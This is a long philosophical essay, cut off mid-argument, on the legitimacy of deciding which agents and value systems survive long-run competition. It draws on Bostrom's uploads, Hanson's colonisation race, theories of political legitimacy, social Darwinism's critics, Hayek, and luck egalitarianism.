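# Who decides which agents and value systems survive in a competitive long-run future, and by what right

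## What is being decided, and what would make a decision legitimate

Over a long future, some kinds of agents and value systems will gain resources while others shrink or vanish. Philosophers and writers on the far future have asked who or what would determine which ones last, and whether anyone could have the right to decide. Most of the arguments come from moral and political philosophy, where people have long asked what entitles a state to rule.

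Bostrom (2004) describes a small version of the problem in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines that people can become uploads, minds produced by copying a human brain's structure into a computer. Some uploads hand more and more of their mental work to specialised modules. They buy time on an arithmetic module to do their accounts, hire a language module to put their thoughts into words, and eventually let an executive module manage their lives. Others prefer to keep their faculties and do the work themselves. Both groups need computers, energy and space. The second group gets less done with what it has, so over time the first outcompetes it, even if nobody intended this.

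The political philosopher John Rawls called the conditions that give rise to questions of fair division the "circumstances of justice". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, these are chiefly a moderate scarcity of material goods and a plurality of views about what is worth pursuing. The uploads meet both conditions. How they divide the resources now also affects who will be there for the next division, a complication that is much weaker in ordinary politics.

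### Individuals, kinds and value systems

An individual, a kind of agent, or a value system can fail to survive. A value system is the set of aims and standards that guides what an agent or a community does with its resources. One of these losses often happens without the others. Individuals die while their kind goes on, and a kind can disappear without a single death if its members lose or suppress the traits that define it. Bostrom allows that some of his hobbyists might survive a struggle for resources only by losing their inclinations, or by permanently suppressing them to stay competitive.

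Value systems are less closely tied to the individuals who hold them. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose numbers grew because the average Hutterite woman had nine children. He contrasts them with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have sworn off having children, so their outlook can last only as long as they keep winning converts.

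Protecting one of the three does not protect the others. A population can fully obey a law against killing while a way of living dies out because its followers have few children or change their minds. A murder wrongs the person murdered, but it is much harder to say whom anyone has wronged when a value system fades and its former holders are all content. In what follows, selection means any process, planned or not, by which some agents or value systems gain in number or resources relative to others.

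The term "outcompeted" is ambiguous too. Bostrom calls the hobbyist type a eudaemonic agent. It keeps consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, even when this makes it less efficient. In the biological sense, eudaemonic agents are outcompeted when they lose their resources to fitter rivals and become extinct. But they might instead live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. Suppose a million of them all survive and their number stays at a million, while a million rivals double in number at regular intervals. After ten doublings, the eudaemonic agents make up less than 0.1% of the total population. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads might double in days.

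Bostrom regards even this as a disaster, because the fast-growing type would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. His verdict rests on a view about which uses of resources that nobody yet owned are better; the million in the example may be living as well as before. A falling share is also not always a loss, since a tenth of a thousand units is more than half of a hundred. Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could be a net benefit if they enlarged the total by enough. Even on his view, the relevant measure seems to be the absolute quantity that eudaemonic agents end up with, compared with what they could have had.

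### Legitimacy and four grounds for it

Legitimacy is the right to make a binding decision, which is different from having the power to make one or making a good one. In a descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. Weber's notion helps explain why people obey, but it is a poor guide to whether they should. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that on such an account indoctrination or mind control would make a state more legitimate. He defines legitimacy as a moral right, held against particular subjects, to impose duties on them, to have them comply, and to use coercion if they do not. Some philosophers use the word to mean only that the coercion is permissible, and leave open whether anyone has a duty to obey.

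Few people would say that winning gives the winner a right, but the difference between legitimacy and good results is easier to overlook. Simmons imagines Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing, imposed by force on people who never agreed to it. Even if it were just the kind of state that Nozick thinks worth having, by his own theory it would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its subjects would. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, makes a similar point about knowledge. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls the inference that they should therefore rule the "expert/boss fallacy". An upload who correctly judged that the hobbyists lead the better lives would not thereby gain a right to hand out the sunlight. Some philosophers reject this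 separation of legitimacy from outcomes and define legitimacy as a minimum of justice, so that a bad enough outcome cancels the right.

Consent is the classic basis for such a right. John Locke held that nobody comes under the political power of another without agreeing to it. On this view, if every upload signed a compact on sharing energy before it took effect, the compact would bind them all. But consent is hard to get, and David Hume objected that actual states have almost always begun in violence. Simmons, who defends the Lockean view, requires that the agreement be free and informed, and he concludes that a state may be legitimate for some of its subjects and not for others. So an arrangement would lack authority over any agent who refused it, and agents who do not yet exist cannot sign at all.

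Basing legitimacy on fair procedure requires less agreement, because people who disagree deeply about what would count as a good outcome may still agree on a fair way of deciding. A colony might, for example, give each resident one vote on its energy rules and treat any result as binding. Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano replies that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. That may well answer the objection for ordinary legislation, but the coin toss is more troubling when survival is at stake. A lottery between two value systems would be perfectly impartial, yet it is hard to believe that the winner would gain a right to extinguish the loser.

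Joseph Raz looks instead to what an authority does for the people under it. His "normal justification thesis" holds that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the first party's directives than by judging for himself. For example, farmers who all have reason not to drain a shared reservoir but cannot measure its level would do better to follow an engineer's quotas. The subjects must do better by reasons they already had, so improving the world at large is not enough. An authority that told one kind of agent to make way for another would therefore have to show that those agents themselves already had reason, perhaps moral reason, to do so. Critics, including Estlund, object that such views confuse knowing best with being entitled to rule. Raz replies that the objection shows only that knowledge is not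 sufficient for authority, and that it may still be necessary.

Rawls offers a fourth ground for legitimacy, reasons that all could accept. His "liberal principle of legitimacy" permits political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. A guarantee of free worship could pass this test if its defenders argued that everyone needs room to live by their convictions, but not if their only argument were that a particular god commands it. Rawls accepted that some ways of life die out even under just institutions. His principle does not require that anyone has actually agreed to the constitution, and Simmons objects that the test may show an arrangement is worth accepting but not whether anyone did accept it. The test also depends on who counts as reasonable. People whose values demand all the available resources will presumably reject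 any constitution that shares those resources out, and a Rawlsian must then either call them unreasonable or concede that the constitution fails the test.

### Who belongs to the group that decides

Votes, agreements and shared reasons all presuppose a group of people whose votes, agreement or reasons count. The boundary problem is the question of who belongs to that group. Voting cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on membership, then who may vote on that, and so on.

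Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* uses Northern Ireland to show that deciding who gets a vote is a practical difficulty. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard those boundaries as little better than gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and more democracy would not reduce their disagreement.

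The political theorists Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot solve the problem of who belongs in the electorate. Arrhenius thinks this is too pessimistic. If democracy is a method of making decisions, it was never meant to choose its own electorate, and we can use the values that justify the method to choose one. If it is an ideal about the fair distribution of power, we can use that ideal to determine who ought to have a share before anyone votes. The regress therefore shows only that a group cannot make itself the right electorate by voting, which leaves open the possibility that a right electorate exists.

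Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, which says that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them in relevant ways. He imagines an American referendum on where to hold a nuclear test. Fallout from a test over the Nevada desert would harm only Americans, but the wind would carry fallout from a test near the southern border to Mexicans. The voters choose the border. Something is clearly wrong with this electorate, which would not be the case if only citizenship mattered.

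But being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to make it. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the same problem, borrows an example from Nozick. Rejected suitors may be deeply affected when the person they courted marries someone else, but they get no vote on the marriage. The chapter concludes that no single principle fixes who should decide, because the answer depends on the practice in question, the values behind it and the circumstances. That seems right about marriages and university appointments, but it is less helpful for selection on a large scale, where there is no settled practice to consult. The all-affected principle is also hard to apply there, because who is affected depends partly on what is decided, since the decision may determine who comes into existence.

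### Survivors' approval

In a hypothetical settlement, a hundred agents share a fixed supply of energy. Sixty want all of it to go to industry, and forty want to keep some for music, games and idleness. The industrial plan passes sixty to forty, the price of energy rises, the forty cannot pay, and after some years they are gone. The settlement then votes on whether the plan was right and approves it sixty to zero, though nobody has changed their mind. If the forty had got their way and outlasted the sixty, the second vote would have unanimously approved their plan instead.

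Survivors' approval is agreement given only by those who still exist after the selection. It is not evidence for one plan over the other, because either plan would have produced it. Any right the settlement had to adopt the industrial plan already existed on the day of the first vote, when forty residents opposed the plan.

Bernard Williams addressed a closely related problem in political philosophy. He proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance, as when a state drills its citizens through schools and broadcasting that it controls. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a rule about how people come by their beliefs, aimed at a kind of circular reasoning. On that reading, the settlement does not violate the principle, because the sixty have sincerely held their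 views from the start and no one has tampered with them. But the electorate changed, and the reasoning is still circular because the decision supplies the approval that is meant to support it. A version of Williams's principle fit for selection would have to cover where the voters came from as well as where their beliefs did.

Approval can also come from agents whom the decision creates. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö observes that major policies change who marries whom and when they conceive children, so that after some generations nobody alive would have been born under the alternative. He compares a future with no people, a future with a few extremely happy people, and a future with many moderately happy ones. Whichever comes about, no one in it would be inclined to protest on their own behalf, because the alternative for each of them was never to have lived. The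 exception is people whose lives are so miserable that they are not worth living. People's approval of the future they live in is therefore evidence that their lives are probably not that bad, but it cannot be used to rank the futures that meet this low standard. Tännsjö still believes that careless disposal of nuclear waste would be wrong, and that the explanation must lie in a moral view on which an act can be wrong without having a victim.

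Bostrom suggests that an upload about to alter itself could give trusted agents, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the alteration if they believed the earlier self would not have approved. A society has no safeguard this simple, because its members already disagreed before the change.

### Four questions for any way of deciding

We can compare ways of settling which agents and value systems survive by asking four questions, the first of which is who decides. It might be nobody, as under open competition, or the winners. It could also be a singleton (a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level), a liberal state, or a voting majority. Parties might bargain over the outcome, or leave it to later and better-informed judgement, or to artificial successors.

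The right to decide which agents and value systems survive has to rest on consent, fair procedure, benefit to those ruled, or reasons that all could accept. That justification has to hold before the selection is complete.

Arrhenius mentions beings who cannot take part in a decision at all, such as animals and future generations, but whom proxies might represent. They have less say than outvoted minorities, who at least had a vote. Tännsjö is sceptical of proxies for the unborn, because the unborn can never hold a proxy to account.

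One question about legitimacy is whether anyone can undo a mistake. An outcome is locked in when later agents cannot change it. Selection tends towards lock-in because the agents most likely to object often no longer exist. Attempts to remedy this can also risk lock-in. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could steer evolution away from the loss of everything people value, but he concedes that creating one may raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime.

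## Open competition, in which no one decides

Selection can occur without anyone choosing which agents survive. It happens whenever agents differ, their differences last or pass to their successors, and some of those differences affect how fast agents gain resources or members. Bostrom's hobbyist uploads lose ground this way, even though no one in his scenario objects to hobbies.

### How shares shift

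Suppose that two groups with different values own all the wealth in the world. The spenders have 99% of it and the savers have 1%. Both earn 4% a year on what they own. The spenders use half of this income for things they enjoy, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. The savers use only a quarter of theirs, and their wealth grows by 3%. The two groups are level after t years, where

99 × 1.02^t = 1 × 1.03^t

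This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. About 942 years from the start, the savers own 99% of all wealth.

The starting shares matter much less than the gap between the growth rates. The ratio of the savers' wealth to the spenders' doubles about every 71 years, so even savers who began with a millionth of the total would match the spenders' wealth after about 1,400 years. But if the savers' wealth grew by 2.1% a year instead of 3%, they would need nearly 4,700 years to get from 1% of the total to half.

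The spenders in this example lose share without anyone taking their wealth. When the savers catch up with them, the spenders own more than eleven thousand times as much as they did at the start, and they have also enjoyed 471 years of spending. If absolute amounts are what matter, they seem to have little to complain about. But growth of this kind probably cannot last. Total wealth would have to increase more than twelve billion times over the full 942 years, and at some point matter and energy run short. Once total wealth stops growing, any further fall in the spenders' share also reduces what they have.

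The example also assumes that both groups keep their habits for nine centuries. The savers' descendants might start spending, the savers might finally spend the money on what they were saving for, or a government might tax them. The arithmetic shows only what would happen if the difference in growth rates lasted.

### Copies and subsistence

Selection also favors those who reproduce more, but Bostrom thinks the present is a misleading guide to its effects. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs whenever they could, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Our inclinations evolved in other conditions and have not adapted to contraception and welfare payments. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects that people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth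 control, though culture might produce these preferences before biology did. He cites findings that Catholic women have about 20% more reproductive success than women of other religions, and that women with a university education have 35% less than women with under seven years of schooling.

Biology slows this process down. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Copyable minds avoid this delay because a copy of an adult is already an adult. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom doubts that any economy could grow as fast as a population of minds that copy themselves freely.

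Expansion into space would not help for long. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume, and therefore its resources, grows with the cube of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Expanding the sphere's radius from 10 to 100 light years takes 90 years and multiplies its volume by a thousand. A population that doubled every ten years would grow 512-fold in that time, so each person would have nearly twice the resources. But the next thousandfold increase in volume takes 900 years, during which the population would grow by a factor of about 10^27. A population that doubled more slowly would still outgrow its resources, but later.

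Unless society limits copying, resources per head fall until most minds can no longer afford another copy. Bostrom calls this a Malthusian era, in which average income stays close to subsistence. He says a programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt. He thinks Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction has seemed wrong for two centuries only because people reproduce slowly and do not much want to reproduce faster.

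At subsistence, whether an upload spends or saves determines whether it survives. An upload that earns just enough to pay for its computing time cannot spend a tenth of that time on music unless the music makes it a better worker. Bostrom considers whether music and jokes might survive as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit may work in a similar way. He doubts this for three reasons. Much animal display serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources than a performance. And signals that use up many resources are often worthless in themselves, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

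Competition can even remove something that all the competitors would like to keep. Bostrom imagines a million people, each of whom wants eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each sees that a single contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The eudaemonic type disappears, although everyone would have preferred to pay into a common fund that saved it. So we cannot infer the competitors' values from the outcome of open competition.

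### The race between the stars

Most of the resources in the universe have no owner. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked how colonists would come to behave if they spread through space for long enough. He wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed this way and left the sky looking as empty as it does. In his model, "seeds" fly between "oases", such as stars, and found colonies that grow and eventually launch seeds of their own.

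Hanson's conclusion depends on several assumptions. The colonists' values must differ or be able to mutate, and each colony must be free to act on its own values. An unoccupied oasis must belong to whoever lands first, because nobody enforces property rights in it. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Finally, the expansion must last long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

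Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let A be the number it must launch for one to survive the flight. A colony at the front, where every oasis is still free, can expect N/A daughter colonies. If N/A were two, colonies at the front would have growth to spare, and some could trade a little of it for speed. They could launch earlier, before they had built as many seeds, or aim at more distant stars and lose more seeds on the way. Those that did so would pull ahead, and if they did not die out, their descendants would form the new front. This would repeat until there was no spare growth left to trade. A stable front therefore moves at the highest average speed at which N/A still equals one, so a colony there that launches a thousand seeds can expect to lose 999 of them.

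Hanson infers that colonists at the front will come to care mainly about whatever keeps them there, even if they didn't at first, because those who preferred to stop and build something would be further back. If the danger is the same for every light year travelled, colonists at the front do best to wait at each oasis until its growth begins to slow, rather than leaving as soon as they can. They also gain enormously from tougher seeds, since a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far.

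Most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the front. In Hanson's model, the stragglers there have the same preferences as their ancestors, so they use what they find to chase the frontier instead of settling down. He compares the expansion to a wildfire in a commons, which burns the kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. The trunks represent resources that cannot support rapid growth. Anyone who hoped to fill those star systems with good lives would find that colonists had already used the best resources to reach the next star.

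Hanson lists several possibilities that his analysis leaves out. Slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow the first one and live on what it ignored. Colonies might agree on property rights or coordinate in some other way. The preferences of those left behind might drift. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also questions whether selection would have many generations to act on, as it does in Hanson's model, where the hops are short. If civilisations could send probes over very long distances, there would be few generations, and competition might favour other strategies.

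Even a race lasting many generations might do little to select between values. A civilisation that wants the universe to contain happy people has reason to expand first and build later, because it will end up with more of them. Its probes would have to carry an extra instruction about what to do in the end. If that slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years, a trivial delay compared with those caused by ordinary accidents on the way. The delay could not grow forever, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

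The reply works only if the colonists keep their intention throughout the journey. Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could make errors in copying the written instruction negligible. He is less confident that anyone could foresee how minds change when they learn, acquire new abilities or combine with other minds. A colony that dropped the plan to stop would lose nothing in the race. The colonists would also use up resources on the way, so even a patient civilisation that kept its purpose would have less left to devote to it.

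### Values that favour expansion

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Upside-focused Colonist Curse* describes a related idea, which it credits to Buhler (2023). Buhler starts from a general version of Hanson's point. Other things being equal, values that encourage expansion will be over-represented among the most powerful agents. This can happen within a civilisation, as its more expansive members acquire more, or between civilisations, as the more expansive ones take more territory. Buhler thinks selection has much more opportunity to act within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless something fixes the civilisation's values early on.

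Buhler calls the thesis trivially true when stated this generally. He makes the more specific claim that concern for suffering is a handicap. If two groups both value pleasure but only one wants to prevent suffering, that group has to ask what harm each step of its expansion might do, and it will sometimes hold back when the other has no reason to. It could try to expand now and deal with suffering later, as the patient civilisation did with happiness, but Buhler argues that prevention is harder to postpone. A war between colonising powers causes suffering when it happens, and so does using sentient programs as labour. By the time the careful group was ready to act, much of the suffering it wanted to prevent would already have happened.

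Readers on the forum questioned how strong this selection would be. One pointed out that nobody has measured it, and that both biological and cultural evolution have produced very diverse results under strong and fairly uniform pressures. Another suggested that greater eagerness to expand gains little extra territory if every serious competitor can travel at close to the speed of light. A third doubted that concern for others is a net disadvantage, since religious people devote much effort to things that do not obviously help them survive, yet still seem to have more children than other people. Another argument, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, was that long-term success requires the growth of knowledge, which requires tolerance and openness to criticism. A society with those habits might correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones.

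Deutsch's argument seems the weakest of these replies to Buhler. A society could be very good at correcting errors about rockets while ignoring the suffering of anyone who had no voice in its debates. The doubts about the strength of the selection effect are more serious. Buhler's example shows which way selection would push if the two groups were otherwise identical, but groups that differ over suffering will also differ in other ways, such as how easily they find allies. The forum's own entry leaves it unclear whether the effect would be significant compared with competing effects.

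### Whether fitness makes the winner better

If a value system wins through thrift, numbers or speed, people may be tempted to count the victory in its favour. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", drew a political lesson from evolution. *Jungle versus Garden*, a commentary on his critic T. H. Huxley, summarises it as the view that government should not interfere with competition among people, just as nothing interferes with competition among animals. Later writers called this kind of view social Darwinism.

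Bostrom uses the example of a plague to argue against the crude view that fitness is enough to make an outcome good. If a disease killed every mammal on Earth, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would conclude that its victory was good. The example is effective because the plague has none of the other qualities we might admire in a winner, such as intelligence or hard work.

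Huxley had explained a century earlier, in *Evolution and Ethics*, why the idea is tempting. "Fittest" suggests "best", which has moral connotations. But fitness depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Huxley accepted that our moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that our immoral ones had too. The thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does, so the fact that a tendency evolved is no reason to prefer it.

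Spencer is harder to refute than his reputation suggests. The philosopher G. E. Moore examined him in "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that criticises attempts to define goodness in terms of some natural property, which Moore called the naturalistic fallacy. Moore found passages in which Spencer shows that some conduct is more evolved and then writes as if he had shown that it is better. Elsewhere, though, Spencer says that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, evolution is at most a sign of what is good, and is a reliable sign only if more evolved creatures have more pleasant lives. Moore thought this position avoided the fallacy but was very hard to establish.

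Moore also allowed that someone could judge, without fallacy, that evolution has so far been progress. But this is an ethical judgement that does not follow from the facts of evolution, and it gives no assurance that progress will continue. The natural laws that produced human beings could, in other circumstances, lead to their extinction. Anyone who expects competition among uploads to bring out the best in them needs an argument about the conditions of that competition, and cannot get that argument from the record of life on Earth.

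Huxley concluded that a decent society has to work against the struggle for existence. It should aim less at the survival of the fittest than at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". The critic Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), the same year Huxley first gave the lecture. Stephen admitted he feared that morality might lose a contest with the whole of nature. This does not affect Huxley's point about what is good, but it matters a great deal for selection. People who restrain themselves may lose to people who do not, in which case fewer and fewer people would agree with Huxley, even though he was right.

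None of these arguments answers someone who says the winners are no better than anyone else but are still entitled to what they have. This claim has some force for the savers, who took nothing from the spenders and own what they put aside. But a claim to one's savings is much narrower than a right to decide which value systems continue, just as a landlord who buys every house in a town does not gain the right to govern it. The savers may also owe something to people who ended up with nothing. The claim of ownership is weaker in Hanson's race, because it rests on having arrived first at places that nobody had agreed to award to the fastest.

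### Hayek and institutions that have survived

The economist Friedrich Hayek had a subtler reason for respecting what survives. He believed that nobody designed most of the rules societies live by. Groups tried different customs concerning property, contracts and promises, and the ones that worked better spread. No planner has all the knowledge that went into this process, because it was scattered among countless people, many of whom could not have put it into words. An inherited rule may therefore serve a purpose its critics cannot see, and people who redesign society from scratch are likely to destroy useful rules they don't understand.

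According to Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek’s Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, Hayek denied that the traditions which win out are necessarily good, and remarked that cockroaches have also lasted a long time without having moral value. He wrote that "Evolution cannot be just", meaning that demands for justice do not apply to such a process. The plague and Huxley's lichens are therefore poor objections to Hayek, because he had already conceded what they show. Moore's criticism would apply to him only if he relied on survival alone as evidence that a rule is good.

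Vanberg thinks some of Hayek's late writing comes close to this, suggesting that deliberate reform is futile because evolution proceeds regardless of what people want. He objects that the claim that successful rules survive is empty if "successful" only means surviving. He uses a tennis tournament as an analogy. Someone who knows the rules of tennis can say what skills the winners will probably have, but someone who knows only that there is a tournament can say almost nothing. So a theory of cultural evolution has to specify the constraints under which the competition takes place.

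For markets, Hayek favoured competition within a framework of law that rules out violence and fraud, protects property and enforces contracts, and he thought people could and should improve this framework. He judged how good an order is by whether it serves the people who live in it. He suggested that the most desirable society is the one we would choose if chance decided our starting position. Vanberg applies the same test to cultural evolution and concludes that deferring to its results makes sense only when suitable rules constrain the process.

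On Vanberg's reading, Hayek's argument gives little support to the contests described earlier in this section. Hayek thought competition needs rules such as property rights, and the race to the stars has no property rights in what the colonists are racing for. Unlimited copying is a harder case. A market in computing time could respect every contract and still bring incomes down to subsistence, and the test of a random starting position leaves open whether to count the copies that exist only because the rules allowed them. A crowded world might pass if we count them, because so many get to live in it, but it probably fails if we count only the people alive when the rules are made.

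Hayek also valued competition because nobody knows the best solutions in advance, so he opposed any exclusive power to experiment that shuts out alternatives. This reasoning supports keeping the competition going, but it doesn't support a winner who has eliminated the competitors, since nobody is then left to show that the winner was mistaken.

### Neo Social Darwinism

Hanson has defended a version of social Darwinism that does not call the winners good. In a blog post, *Neo Social Darwinism*, he argues that anyone who wants to promote something long after their death must now promote things that will last, or that will lead to other things that last, and that will tend to favour their aim later. Natural selection is our main theory of what lasts, so he concludes that people with long-term aims should study it. The aim can be anything, so a person who loves chamber music might ask what kinds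 of families or schools tend to endure and also keep people playing quartets.

This is almost exactly the use of evolution that Moore accepted. He thought we may learn from evolution what we can achieve and by what means, but not what is worth achieving. He called this bearing on ethics humble and ancillary, and thought writers rarely kept to it. The plague does not refute the advice either, because a mammal that wanted mammals to survive would have had excellent reasons to study the pathogen.

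Hanson also expects evolutionary considerations to affect people's strategies so deeply that they will seem almost as important as X. He writes that people are bad at telling very useful means from ultimate ends, so evolving well will feel much like an end in itself to those who follow his advice. This prediction may be true, but it is also a warning. Suppose the music lover finds that quartets survive best as background music for factory work, and later that factories do better with no music. Someone who has come to care about evolving well might give up quartets, which the advice was meant to promote, and feel successful. The objections of Moore and Huxley would then apply again.

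He also dismisses the charge that such views derive values from facts. He thinks it counts no more against social Darwinism than against any other definite claim about what is valuable, and that the idea that morals are independent of evolution makes less sense once we see that each culture's morals evolved. A reader objected in the comments that this confuses how we arrive at a theory with the theory itself. Our beliefs about physics also came through a cultural process, but it doesn't follow that the physical facts depend on our culture. The objection assumes that there are comparable moral facts. But even someone who doubts this can distinguish between asking where a value came from and asking whether to keep it.

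Hanson argues that evolutionary analysis does not obviously recommend war or genocide, since aggressors risk retaliation and lose possible allies, and a culture may do better in the long run if it keeps its principles even when betrayal would benefit it. But he does not guarantee that the analysis will never recommend them. If it did, most moral theories would give us reason to reject the recommendation. Hanson replies that he doubts people will always obey their principles, and that cultural evolution may outlive those principles anyway. Both claims may be true, but neither shows that the principles are wrong.

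### A process without an author

If nobody decides which value systems survive, it is not obvious that anyone can complain of an illegitimate decision. When shares drift from spenders to savers, nobody has made a decision that binds anyone else. Hayek's remark about evolution and justice seems correct in this respect. A purely natural process of selection can be terrible without being illegitimate. An ice age that killed every orchard, for example, would be a disaster, but it would be odd to call it an abuse of authority.

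When agents live under laws, someone's decisions usually affect which of them survive. Bostrom points out that the way a society is organised partly determines which types are fit. If courts protect the savers' accounts and police evict uploads who cannot pay for computing time, these officials are using force under particular rules, and they need a right to do so. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that the market decided, because the market consists partly of the rules they enforce. Vanberg's reading of Hayek leads to the same conclusion, since people can choose and revise the framework of a competition.

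Even so, not every result of competition is a hidden decision. The spenders might lose ground under legitimate rules, through choices that were theirs to make, and it would still be sad if everything they cared about disappeared. Under other rules the same loss might be an injustice, for example if the savers had written the tax code and excluded the spenders from the vote. The figures of 471 and 942 years would be the same in both cases, so one would have to look at the rules to tell whether the loss was unjust.

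The case is harder when people could change the outcome together but not individually. Bostrom's million people who fail to save the eudaemonic type are in this position. None of them exercised authority, so there is no illegitimate ruler to blame. They may still be at fault for not creating an institution that could act, at least if they understood what was happening and could have agreed on one without sacrificing too much.

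Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that whether future colonists plunder what they find or use it sparingly depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but life has competed with very little coordination on larger scales, and our descendants might do the same. Once the fastest colonizing seeds have launched, perhaps nobody will be able to catch them or enforce a rule against them. Before launch, some people may still be able to stop them or set conditions, and if those people let the seeds go, they have made a decision that others could ask them to justify.

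## The ants and the grasshopper, and what winners owe to losers

Losing a competition does not always kill the loser at once. The spenders in the earlier example might end up poor among rich savers who could keep them alive at little cost. If the savers refuse and the spenders die out, both competition and the savers' choice explain the outcome.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and philosopher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the short story *The ants and the grasshopper* (2023) about this choice. It repeatedly retells Aesop's fable, in which a starving grasshopper asks a colony of ants for food in winter. The ants usually refuse, but their reasons change from one version to the next.

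### Desert and luck

In the first version, the grasshopper admits that it sang all summer and lost track of time, and the ants turn away in disgust. In a later version, the grasshopper stored food but a flash flood destroyed its supply, and the ants feed it generously. The ants evidently think it matters why the grasshopper is hungry.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction in 1981. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the gambler should have foreseen the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that nobody chose to run. Someone whose shares fall in value has bad option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Dworkin held that equality requires compensation only for bad brute luck, provided people began with equal resources and had a chance to insure. The flood looks like brute luck, at least if the grasshopper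 could not have insured its grain. The singing hardly involves luck, because winter comes every year.

Philosophers who build on this distinction are called luck egalitarians. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes their ideal society as one in which people's prospects are unequal only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacks this ideal in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). In one case she discusses, a reckless, uninsured driver causes a crash and is badly injured. Luck egalitarianism seems to permit everyone else to let him die. Anderson answers that negligent drivers do not deserve to die for lack of health care, and that a society that abandons them fails to show them equal respect and concern.

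Some luck egalitarians reply that society may protect imprudent people because their capacity for choice is limited. Anderson doubts that citizens could accept this reasoning and keep their self-respect. The ants would be giving the grasshopper grain while telling it that they consider it unfit to run its own life.

A less insulting reply is that fault weakens a claim to help without cancelling it. If the ants have only one meal to spare, they should give it to the flood victim before the singer, but if they have plenty, the singer's fault is a poor reason to let it starve. Dworkin's theory is compatible with this. Class notes from Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2017* (2017) point out that he was defining equality as one important value among others, so even if the grasshopper cannot complain of inequality, the ants may have other reasons to feed it.

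One such reason is the duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger when the sacrifice is fairly small. Rulli and Wendler accept this duty in *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, and argue that people who could reasonably avoid needing rescue ought to take precautions. They apply this to some uninsured Americans, whom doctors must treat in an emergency whether or not they can pay. Their view fits the first version of the fable better than the ants' disgust does. The ants should feed the grasshopper, and the grasshopper has wronged them by making them do it. It might owe them some work in the spring, and one of Ngo's readers asked why it couldn't trade labour for food.

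The disgust also depends on the assumption that the grasshopper could have worked as ants do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* raises the possibility that a person's effort is inseparable from their talent. If so, some of what looks like laziness is brute luck too.

### Incentives

In the second version, the ants are sympathetic, but they think that feeding procrastinators would encourage procrastination and eventually cause a shortage. Ngo mocks them by having them walk off with a flicker of pride at being too clever to help. But their worry is serious, and the economist James Buchanan analysed it in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025.

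Suppose that feeding the grasshopper takes 10 measures of the ants' grain each winter, and watching it starve would be as bad for them as losing 50. In any single winter, they do better to feed it. The grasshopper can work this out, so it sings every summer, and the ants give up 10 measures every winter. If a single refusal would teach it to store food, the ants would be better off overall from the sixth winter on. But they would have to bear the loss of 50 first, and when winter comes they prefer to lose 10.

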